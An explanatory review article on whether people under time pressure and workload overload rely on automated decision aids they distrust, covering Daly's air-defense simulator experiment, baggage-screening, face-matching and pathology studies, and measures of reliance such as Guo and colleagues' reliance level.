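# Reliance on unreliable automation under time pressure and overload

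## What reliance, unreliability and overload mean

Reliance on automation means acting on the output of an automated system, or leaving the system in charge, whatever one thinks of it. Pilots rely on autopilots, and baggage screeners rely on software that flags weapons in X-ray images. Automation is unreliable when it is wrong often enough that following it without checking causes errors. The people who supervise such systems often have too much to do and too little time. Researchers in psychology and in human-machine teaming (the design and study of people and automated systems that share a task) disagree about whether people in this position fall back on systems they know or suspect to be faulty, and whether they are wrong to do so.

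An air-defense operator might have forty objects on her screen and five seconds for each. Software labels every object as hostile or harmless, and she knows from exercises that about one label in five is wrong. She can open the radar track and judge for herself, which takes longer than five seconds, or accept the label and move on. The software is a decision aid, an automated system that gives a person advice, a classification or a recommended action. If she accepts the label, she relies on it, even if she thinks poorly of it. When the label is an alert and she does what it calls for, her reliance is called compliance.

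Organizations often prefer to have software recommend and a person decide, so that humans stay in control (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*). Whether this works is disputed. Meaningful human control, as usually defined, requires that the system respond to human reasons and that at least one person understand it well enough to answer for it. If the operator follows a wrong label and people die, the result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because of the part an automated system played. Or the operator may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure over which she had little control.

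### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behavior of using a system, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use only if circumstances permit. Time, effort and workload affect whether a person acts on the intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on but not have time.

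The opposite case, in which a person has to rely on a system without trusting it highly, matters more here. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that this may happen in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experimenters measure the use of AI advice. The air-defense operator is in that position if she has no time to open the radar track. To find out whether people rely on systems they distrust, an experimenter needs both a questionnaire about trust and a log of clicks, because neither one measures both trust and reliance.

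Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in that ability. An operator who correctly believes that her aid is right 80 percent of the time has well-calibrated trust, but she may still have no idea which of its labels are wrong.

### How often a system is wrong

In a baggage-screening experiment reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), a decision aid showed a red or green signal for each X-ray image and was right 85 percent of the time. Rieger and colleagues call this aid "reliable" when they set out their hypotheses and "only moderately reliable" when they explain why it did not help. Both descriptions are fair, because an aid's value depends on how well people do without it as well as on its error rate.

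The two signals also differed in reliability. In each block of 60 images, half contained a gun or a knife, and the aid made eight false alarms and one miss. It therefore showed red 37 times, wrongly in 8 of them (about one in five), and green 23 times, wrongly in one. Someone who checks the red signals and accepts the green ones is making a sensible distinction, which the overall accuracy of 85 percent does not show.

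### Task load, workload and time pressure

Task load is the demand a job puts on a person, such as the number of objects she has to handle. Workload is the mental effort she puts into meeting that demand. ISO 10075-1, the international standard on mental workload, makes a similar distinction between outside demand, which it calls "mental stress", and its effect on the person, which it calls "mental strain". *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (2026) explains that strain depends on the person's abilities, experience and ways of coping as well as on the demand. Handling forty objects may therefore exhaust a recruit but only keep a veteran busy.

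An experimenter can set task load directly by putting more objects on the screen, but has to measure workload, usually through self-report or bodily signs. Higher workload does not always hurt performance. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes the relation between workload and performance as an inverted U, in which people make more errors when a task is so easy that their attention drifts, and again when the tasks are too many or too difficult. Only the second condition is overload. Going from two objects to eight might make an operator more alert, so an experiment that raises task load without measuring workload does not show whether it overloaded anyone.

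Time pressure means having less time for a decision than one needs to make it well. It often occurs with multitasking, which is doing several tasks at once or switching among them, but either can occur alone. Participants in the baggage experiment had a single image to examine and no other task, with a countdown of five seconds in one group and ten in the other. A night-shift controller with four displays and no deadline is multitasking without time pressure. The difference matters for reliance because a countdown limits how long a person can examine the evidence, whereas a competing task may keep her from examining it at all. The air-defense operator faces both, so a laboratory study that varies only one of them covers only part of her situation.

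### Misuse, disuse and complacency

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

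False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. In the laboratory test of the baggage aid, half the images contained a weapon. If only one bag in a hundred did, the same aid, with the same rates of hits and false alarms, would show red for about 27 bags in every hundred, and about 26 of those signals would be false. A screener would have good reason to start disregarding the red signal, but she would then be likely to miss the weapon when it came. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for automating a job without enough regard for the people who must work with the result, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine does not do. They hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes designers and managers part of the cause.

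Misuse produces two kinds of mistake. The air-defense operator makes a commission error if she acts on wrong automated advice, for example by treating an airliner as hostile because the software labeled it so. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a missile because the software gave no warning of it. Many such mistakes come from automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves instead of seeking and weighing other information. A single mistake does not prove automation bias, because anyone who sensibly follows an aid that is right 80 percent of the time will sometimes be wrong.

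A complacent operator checks an automated system less often than its reliability calls for. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, she does so less often than some proper rate, and performance suffers as a result. The third part has drawn criticism because it makes complacency detectable only after something has gone wrong, and an operator who never checks may go years without a failure. The alternative, comparing her rate of checking with an optimal one, is fairer, but someone has to work out the optimal rate, which falls as the system improves and as her other duties become more urgent.

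In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people attend to the manual tasks. Merritt and colleagues build on this account and describe an experiment consistent with it. Operators with several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant, while reliability made no difference to the complacency of operators with a single task. On this account, people can be complacent without thinking highly of the automation. Merritt and colleagues note that other work may draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low, and that attending to the manual tasks instead may be rational if the aid is very reliable.

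### Measuring reliance

Experimenters have often measured reliance by counting how often people accept advice, a simple measure that is easy to misinterpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) connects this practice to older research on human advisors, in which a "judge" hears a suggestion and decides what to do with it.

Suppose an operator must sort 100 objects into two classes, and her aid is right about 80 of them. Because there are only two classes, she is correct whenever she follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The table gives invented figures for a calm operator and a hurried one.

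| | Calm operator | Hurried operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Answers accepted (of 100) | 88 | 97 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 81 |

The calm operator is correct in 84 cases, more than the aid would manage alone, even though accepting 88 answers from an aid that is right only 80 times looks like over-reliance. Another operator could accept exactly 80 answers and be correct in only 60 cases, if she followed 60 of the right answers and all 20 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor measure of decision quality. It has to be read together with the rate of following when the aid is wrong (60 percent for the calm operator, 90 percent for the hurried one) and joint accuracy, the share of decisions that person and aid together get right.

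In this example, the hurried operator follows three more right answers than the calm one but also six more wrong ones, so hurry leads to three fewer correct decisions. But whether she relies on the aid too much depends on how well she would have done without it under the same time pressure. If she would have been correct 65 times, accepting nearly all of the aid's answers gains her 16 correct decisions. An experiment that tests people without the aid only when they have plenty of time doesn't allow this comparison.

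People who accept more of an aid's advice can also get better results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data, with explanations for all of them. The first group accepted the advice about 65 percent of the time and the second 74 percent. When the AI was wrong, the first group followed it 56 percent of the time and the second 65 percent, though the differences on this measure across the experiment's four displays were within the range of chance. Joint accuracy was 62 percent in the first group and 67 percent in the second. The fuller display made people agree more often without making them better at spotting errors, and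 their accuracy rose because most of the advice was good. Accepting all of it would have made them correct 75 percent of the time. Participants were not in a hurry, since the program kept each car on the screen for at least 20 seconds.

Results like these have a puzzling feature, which Guo and colleagues identify in earlier experiments. A team that does worse than its aid alone seems to rely on the aid too little. Yet if every accepted error counts as over-reliance, the same team also seems to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by looking only at cases in which the person's own first answer differs from the aid's. Their reliance level is

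γ = Pr(final answer = aid's answer | aid's answer ≠ person's own answer).

The restriction excludes agreement that the advice did not cause. Two independent judges who are right 80 and 75 percent of the time will agree on 65 of 100 two-choice cases. Under this definition, a person over-relies when her γ is higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information and the same two answers to choose from. Guo and colleagues divide the payoff she loses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from siding with the aid too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases, and it can occur even when her γ matches that of the rational decision-maker.

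The method requires the person's own answer before she sees the advice, and an operator with five seconds for each object may never form one. Other measures are less demanding, but many studies do not report those either. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They dropped several that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

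Researchers who have put people under load interpret the results in three ways. One view, based on an Air Force experiment on task load, is that overload makes people rely more on automation even when they distrust it. A second view is that the effect depends on the task. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) halved the time for inspecting each bag, and aided performance suffered if the advice came before the person's own inspection but not if it came afterward. A third view is that relying more under load is often reasonable, because a hurried person may judge worse than the aid and checking takes time that other tasks need.

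## The view that overload makes people rely on systems they distrust

People usually use automation more when they trust it more. According to the view examined here, overload weakens this link, so people with too much to do follow a system even though they distrust it. If that is right, warning operators about faulty software may not work when they are busiest. An operator could believe and remember the warning and still accept most of the software's recommendations.

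### How load separates reliance from trust

Checking an automated answer takes time and attention away from other tasks. The air-defense operator has 200 seconds to deal with forty objects. Suppose that checking a label by opening the radar track takes eight seconds and that accepting a label takes no time. She can then check at most 25 objects and has to accept at least 15 labels without checking them, and about three of those will be wrong. If only 16 objects appeared in the same 200 seconds, she could check them all with more than a minute to spare. She distrusts the software equally in both cases, but she has to rely on it when there are too many objects to check.

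Load can also change what she does before she runs out of time. Let p be the chance that a label is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong label, t the time that a check takes, and v the value of a second of her attention elsewhere. If a check always catches the error, it is worth making when

pL > vt.

Operators who distrust a system think it is likely to be wrong, so p is high. Load raises v, the value of their time, because with more aircraft on the screen, a second spent on one leaves more undone elsewhere. If v rises enough, checking is no longer worth the time, even if p stays high. People don't calculate this for each aircraft, but they may behave roughly as if they did.

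The inequality does not account for memory. A person who is following several threats at once may forget a warning about the software. Daly (2002) took up this possibility in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, after reading Gregory Fields's earlier thesis from the same institute. Fields had put people in a simulated command post where an enemy might have altered the information, and had given them a source they could contact to verify it. Participants explained afterward that they had been too busy to contact the source or had forgotten that they could. These failures differ because someone who is too busy to check still knows that she ought to.

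An operator who no longer checks has to choose between a slow manual procedure and a fast automated one. Daly argues that people generally prefer the option that takes less attention and effort, and that following advice is often that option. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) had 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty, predict the next number in a sequence, see an AI partner's prediction and then give a final answer. When the two predictions differed, participants took slightly longer to overrule the partner than to side with it.

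People can also follow automated advice despite visible evidence that it is wrong. Daly cites a 1997 study by Conejo and Wickens of a tool that highlighted targets for Army pilots. When the tool highlighted the wrong object, the pilots were very likely to choose it, although they knew what the real target was and could see it on the display.

### The Air Force experiment

Daly tested the idea on 40 people. Most were officers studying at the institute, and the rest were students in a university program that trains future officers. In a simulator, each played a weapons director, the crew member aboard an AWACS radar aircraft who sends fighters against approaching planes. They had to defend the airspace around Malta and attack enemy bases if they had aircraft to spare.

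A software agent recommended which aircraft to send against which target. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and careful mouse positioning. Each recommendation stayed on the screen for a few seconds, during which participants could accept it with one click. They could also accept all the current recommendations with a single menu command. Participants who had time could right-click to see the reasons for a recommendation.

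Daly divided the participants into four groups of ten as they arrived. Everyone then had about an hour of training, including two 15-minute practice rounds. Daly presented the agent favorably, as the work of experienced weapons directors, and a training slide claimed that novices who used it scored as well as experts. Two groups then read an ordinary mission briefing. The other two read that an enemy had apparently attacked the software, that the display still worked correctly, and that tests had shown the recommendations to be about 15 percent less effective and reliable. In each pair, one group had to deal with about 2.5 times as many friendly and hostile aircraft as the other.

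The simulator's measure of load was about three times as high in the heavily loaded groups as in the lightly loaded ones. Of the 20 participants under heavy load, 17 described their workload as high, and 18 of the 20 under light load described theirs as low. Participants also answered seven questions about trust before and after the mission, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the group averages.

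| Group | Trust before | Trust after | Recommendations accepted | Lowest and highest individual rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, no warning | 5.0 | 4.7 | 82% | 63% and 100% |
| Light load, warning | 5.3 | 3.5 | 42% | 0% and 66% |
| Heavy load, no warning | 5.0 | 4.9 | 84% | 61% and 100% |
| Heavy load, warning | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62% | 42% and 78% |

Load made almost no difference to people who had no reason to doubt the agent. Among people who had read the warning, those under heavy load accepted 20 percentage points more of the agent's recommendations than those under light load, although they trusted the agent no more. Under light load, acceptance was about 41 points lower with the warning than without it, so the heavier load undid about half of the warning's effect on acceptance. One heavily loaded participant gave the agent a trust score of 2.9 but accepted 78 percent of its recommendations.

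Daly argues that the lightly loaded participants had time to track the situation and direct their aircraft deliberately, while the heavily loaded ones switched to the faster method to keep a feeling of control. The results fit this explanation better than the idea that participants forgot the warning. All 20 people who had read it answered yes when a questionnaire asked whether their scenario had involved information warfare. The question may have reminded them of something they did not have in mind during the mission, but their low trust scores also suggest that they remembered the warning. The heavily loaded participants seem to have lacked the time to act on it.

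Daly also draws on the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people under strain abandon what they have recently learned and fall back on older, simpler responses. This fits the result poorly, because participants learned to direct aircraft by hand in the first practice round and met the agent's recommendations only in the second. If strain had driven them back to what they learned first, they would have used the agent less. The lower effort of clicking explains the result more simply, though both skills were less than two hours old.

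### How far the experiment supports the view

The view concerns systems that people distrust, but Daly's participants were closer to undecided. On the trust scale, 3 meant "disagree" and 4 meant "agree", with no neutral answer, so the averages of 3.5 and 3.4 were almost exactly between the two. The same people had averaged about 5 before the mission, so they had lost a good deal of trust, but on average they did not think the agent untrustworthy. The briefing also gave them little reason to think so. If the recommendations had been perfect before the attack, a 15 percent drop would still have left most of them sound.

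The software actually had no fault. Daly had wanted to corrupt the information during the mission, but the computers were too weak to run the simulator in the mode this required. So the participants who accepted 62 percent of the recommendations were taking sound advice more often than those who accepted 42 percent. The simulator also kept a running score of aircraft destroyed and lost, but Daly analyzed acceptance rather than the scores. The experiment therefore can't show that overload leads people into commission errors, although Daly warns of them as a likely consequence.

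The statistical evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. Daly compared the groups in pairs, and the 20-point difference between the two warned groups was only narrowly significant, with a margin of error that runs from about 2 points to about 37. Showing that load changes the effect of distrust requires comparing the effect of load among the warned participants (20 points) with its effect among the others (2 points). Daly did not report this comparison. Based on the averages and spread in the thesis, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 9. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eighteen, which just misses the usual threshold of one in twenty. The unwarned groups also already accepted more than 80 percent of the recommendations, so load had little room to push them higher.

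With ten people in a group, one unusual person can greatly affect the result. One participant with a light workload who had read the warning accepted none of the recommendations. Excluding that person reduces the difference between the two warned groups from 20 points to about 15.

The individual scores in the thesis show a strong correlation between trust and reliance across all 40 participants (0.68). Among the warned participants, each additional point of trust went with nearly 20 more points of acceptance under a light load and about 8 under a heavy load. We would expect this difference if overload weakens the link between trust and reliance, but the groups are again so small that it could easily be due to chance.

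Three of the trust questionnaire's seven questions asked how willing participants had been to accept the agent's recommendations, which is close to asking whether they had accepted them. This overlap may account for some of the correlation between trust and acceptance. But it should also have raised the trust scores of the heavily loaded group, which accepted more recommendations. Because those scores stayed low anyway, the flaw strengthens the experiment's evidence on this point.

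Part of the rise in acceptance could come from how the simulator counted clicks on the menu command that accepted everything at once. With more aircraft in play, more recommendations may have been waiting at any moment, and a single use of the command would then have accepted more of them. Also, none of the participants had ever worked as a weapons director. An experienced director might have found the heavier load manageable, or might have trusted her own judgment enough to keep directing aircraft by hand. Daly recommended repeating the experiment with actual weapons directors.

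The experiment reached a wider audience in 2004, when Biros, Daly and Gunsch published it in *Group Decision and Negotiation* as "The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection". Later researchers, including Pearson (2016), cite the article when discussing reliance on automation under increased workload. The title is misleading about the task, because participants learned about the attack in the briefing and the recommendations contained no deception for them to detect.

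### Missed failures and unchecked advice

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides better evidence that competing tasks draw attention away from automation. In the study, 40 people flew a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine caught only some, and the participants had to notice the rest. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

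After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed at a constant level were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So participants could spot the failures, but they had too little attention to spare in the fuller simulation. This fits the attention account in Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

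The errors here were omission errors, whereas Daly studied whether people act on recommendations. The two experiments also differ in what they reveal about trust. A routine that performs steadily may lull people into trusting it, in which case they both trust it and rely on it more than its reliability warrants. The finding that multitasking makes people miss failures supports the view's claim that load reduces checking, but it does not establish that people rely on a system despite distrusting it.

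Daly cites work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick for the claim that people verify less as verification becomes more demanding. The experiment they published in 1999 does not quite show this. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a study with the same design, in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, reported when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and reacted to gauges that strayed into a danger zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do, while the other half had only the instruments. Everyone had the same tasks to do at once, so the experiment measured the effect of having an aid, not of load.

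Its results still matter because the experimenters had told participants that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (a response rate of about 59 percent), and participants without it missed 0.18 (a response rate of 97 percent).

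The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the gauges or the map contradicted. Participants could have checked them with little more than a look at another part of the same screen, but they followed 3.92 of the six on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They put it at about 82 percent, but the aid was right about 94 percent of the time when it gave an instruction.

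Low opinions of the aid still had some effect. The more wrong instructions a participant believed the aid had given, the fewer she tended to follow (a correlation of −0.44). The best predictor of following them was the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66). Overall, participants with the aid gave about 89 correct responses in 100, against 84 for those without it. They found the session just as difficult, though, so the aid does not seem to have left them with spare attention for checking its instructions.

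### Time pressure

Daly's software never failed, but Rice and Keller tested time pressure with an aid that made mistakes in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009). Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants who had less time to evaluate the aid's advice depended on it more. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made joint performance worse when the aid's reliability was low.

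Unlike Daly's experiment, this one shows that performance suffers when people under pressure depend on a poor aid. It is less informative about distrust, because people can depend more on a poor aid without distrusting it. A hurried person may have had too little time to find out how poor the aid was. The effect was also not always harmful, since performance improved when the aid was reliable. Rice and Keller suggest that time pressure might help people who use a good aid too little.

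Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009). Participants matched missiles to missions and could call on automation for help. When the researchers tightened the time requirements toward the end of the session, participants called on the automation significantly more often, as the researchers had expected, but the way they solved the problem did not clearly change.

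This fits poorly with the idea that a fast automated route replaces a slow manual one. The planners seem to have kept their methods and asked for help more often, though they may have changed strategy too slightly for the experiment to detect. They may also have asked for more help because of practice, since the pressure came late in the session, when they had used the automation for longer. Either way, relying more on a useful tool is very different from following advice one has reason to doubt.

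Stress alone does not appear to have the same effect as time pressure. McGuire and Bernkopf gave half of their participants a standard stress test, which makes people feel judged and out of control, and the other half a harmless version. Saliva samples confirmed that the first group had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. All the participants then worked without time pressure alongside two AI partners, after being told that both were right about 90 percent of the time. In fact, one was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent.

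When their first answer differed from a partner's, participants sided with the better partner more often than with the worse one. Overall, stress did not change how often they deferred to either partner. Among men who did not know that correct answers earned money, stress reduced reliance on the better partner. The sample was smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The result fits the idea that people rely on automation because they lack the time or attention to do anything else, and does not support the idea that feeling stressed is enough to make them rely on it.

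Most of these experiments used simulators from the 1990s and 2000s, with aids that gave short instructions or highlighted an object on a screen. Current AI systems can produce long, persuasive explanations, which might make checking easier or give a busy person more to read. Romeo and Conti (2025) observe in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on automation bias in workplaces that use AI is still limited.

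### What would help if the view is right

If overload is the main cause, telling people that a system is faulty will not be enough, and it would be better to lighten the load or make checking quicker. Daly proposes adding personnel when a system's reliability is in doubt, and showing its reliability on the screen so that operators keep it in mind. Skitka tested two related measures in a second experiment, with 144 students who flew the same kind of simulation alone or in pairs. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither the second person nor the prompt reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed, which averaged 3.25 out of six.

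Adding a second crew member and prompting operators to verify may both have been too weak to test the idea. The second crew member had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to do, so the crew had an extra person but also extra work. A prompt to verify does not reduce the operator's workload or shorten the check. Neither measure clearly lowered v or t in the inequality.

Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed. Participants who learned about the typical errors people make with automated aids, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6 wrong instructions on average, against 3.8 after the normal training. Both groups had the same time and tasks, so at least some of the unchecked reliance in this experiment must have had a cause other than overload.

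## The view that the effect depends on the task

Some experiments on time pressure and workload have found that people rely on automation more than usual, while others have found less reliance or little change. After comparing such results, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task or the setting. If so, the claim that overload makes people follow faulty systems is too general to be useful. When hurried, the air-defense operator might accept bad labels if she sees them before the radar track but resist them if she sees them afterward.

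### Baggage screening and visual search

In Rieger and Manzey's two baggage experiments, every participant inspected X-ray images under two time limits, 4.5 and 9 seconds per image. Some participants had no aid, some had a highly reliable aid, and others had an aid of low reliability. In the first experiment, participants saw the aid's advice before they inspected the image. In the second, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made a final decision.

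When the advice came first, the shorter time limit reduced performance whether or not people had an aid, but when the advice came second, it reduced performance only for people without one. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

The lack of any improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that hurried people simply accept what software recommends, because those with the highly reliable aid would then have improved under the shorter limit by coming closer to its accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiments as a case of people relying less on automation when time was short. Overall performance is only an indirect sign of reliance, though, because a person can accept more advice and also get worse at choosing which advice to accept.

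It is less clear why the order would matter. An operator who sees the advice last has already formed a judgment, and the aid can still correct it if haste has made it worse. If she sees the advice first, she may spend her few seconds trying to confirm it, or may ignore it and search as if she had no help. These explanations are conjecture. The order also differed only between the two experiments, so some other difference between them could have contributed.

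Rieger and colleagues, whose baggage-screening aid was right 85 percent of the time and gave its advice first, also found no sign that hurried people depended on it more. Participants were correct on 90.4 percent of images with a ten-second limit and 83.7 percent with a five-second limit. The aid slightly lowered accuracy, from 88.3 to 86.3 percent, and the shorter limit reduced accuracy by about the same amount with and without it. Rieger and colleagues think earlier experiments may have found greater dependence because those experiments set harsher time limits. They also point out that ignoring some of the aid's advice made sense, since participants did better without it.

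The second explanation fits the unhurried group better than the hurried one. On a standard measure of the ability to tell bags with weapons from harmless ones, the ten-second group scored 2.81, the five-second group 1.96 and the aid alone 2.59. The hurried participants would probably have done better by following the aid more, but they did not detectably do so.

Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports a later pair of experiments with a different outcome. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, which they uncovered piece by piece with the mouse. Time pressure made unaided people worse at the task, but not people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less when they were under time pressure and when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that they followed the advice without checking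 it thoroughly. People with the aid still did worse than the aid alone at every level of time pressure.

These results give some support to the view that pressure increases reliance. But people with less time can uncover less of an image no matter how much they trust the aid, so a shorter search is weak evidence that they have chosen to rely on it.

### Matching faces

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher had 129 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants then gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again, with no time limit. They knew from the instructions that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. The table's figures for first answers are calculated from the other averages that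 Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

As in the second baggage experiment, the advice came after participants had made their own judgment, and it offset much of the harm from hurrying. The performance gap between the shortest and longest viewing times shrank from about five points to about two. Participants would still have done far better by accepting every answer the system gave.

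Hua and colleagues interpret the larger number of changed answers under time pressure as greater reliance on the system. They also caution that hurried participants were wrong more often at first, so a highly accurate system contradicted them more often and gave them more occasions to change their answers. Dividing the share of changed answers by the share of wrong first answers roughly corrects for this, and gives 48 percent at two seconds, 49 percent at five and 46 percent at ten. The correction is imprecise because the system also contradicted some right answers, but it suggests that hurried participants were hardly more willing to change their answers when the system disagreed with them.

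The system made two errors at each viewing time. After participants saw these wrong answers, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 percent at two seconds, 45 percent at five and 31 percent at ten. The differences were within the range of chance, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that two errors per condition were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Confidence was more clearly related to reliance. Participants who had guessed their first answer switched to the system's answer in 30 percent of cases when it was right and in 33 percent when it was wrong. Those who had been certain switched in about 7 percent of cases either way. People therefore switched more often when they were unsure, but their uncertainty did not help them tell good advice from bad.

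### Experienced pathologists

Most participants in these experiments were novices, but Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work in pathology. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, on the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

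Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the level of tumor cells that one kind of genetic test requires. They found automation bias in 38 of 560 aided judgments (about 7 percent), meaning that a participant who had been correct without help became wrong when the AI system was wrong. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without it, so time pressure did not make such errors more frequent.

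However, the errors were larger under time pressure. In the 19 cases with the countdown, estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure seems to make automation bias more severe. But the errors varied so much that the difference of about eight points has a standard error of about six, so it could easily be due to chance.

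The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Rosbach and colleagues modeled each aided estimate as a weighted combination:

aided estimate = β₀ + β₁ × unaided estimate + β₂ × AI estimate.

With the countdown, the weight of the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight of the AI estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A second measure, which runs from 0 for ignoring the AI estimate to 1 for adopting it, showed a statistically significant rise from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced participants relied on the AI system less.

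These increases may have the same flaw as the count of changed answers in the face-matching experiment. Hurried people made worse unaided estimates, with an average error of 15.3 points compared with 13.6. A less accurate unaided estimate predicts the same person's answer two weeks later less well, which lowers its weight in the model and can raise the weight of the AI estimate, even if the person gives the AI system no more attention than before. Nobody repeated the task without the AI system either, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between two judgments of a difficult image.

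The AI system was useful on the whole, reducing the average error to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. But in the 67 cases where participants crossed the 25 percent line to agree with the AI system, they gave up a correct answer in 38 and corrected a wrong one in the other 29.

### Higher workload with less trust or more checking

In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A software map of past bomb sites and enemy territory favored one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. After choosing, the students rated their workload and their trust in each source. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, but their choice of route did not differ significantly.

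Pearson and colleagues suggest that working out whether an aid deserves trust takes effort, and that people with a high workload have less attention to spare for it. A busy person might then distrust an aid because she has not had time to learn what it can do. This would help explain why some people neglect good automation when they are busiest.

The experiment is weak evidence about overload because Pearson and colleagues gave every student the same task and did not vary the workload. Distrusting the map may itself have made the choice harder. The workload questions also had low internal consistency (a reliability coefficient of 0.49, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), and workload accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Each student made a single choice, and the map displayed information without explicitly recommending a route. The results do agree with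 Daly's experiment that a difference in trust need not produce a difference in reliance.

A sleep-loss experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology directly measured how much people checked an automated aid. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system while also recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicking on an icon to confirm a communication link. When a fault occurred, the aid gave a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on tanks, valves and graphs to reveal the readings. They had been warned that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Each student worked one session by day and one before dawn, after more than 20 hours awake.

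Near the end of the second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 27. The tired students had also been checking more carefully all along. They looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

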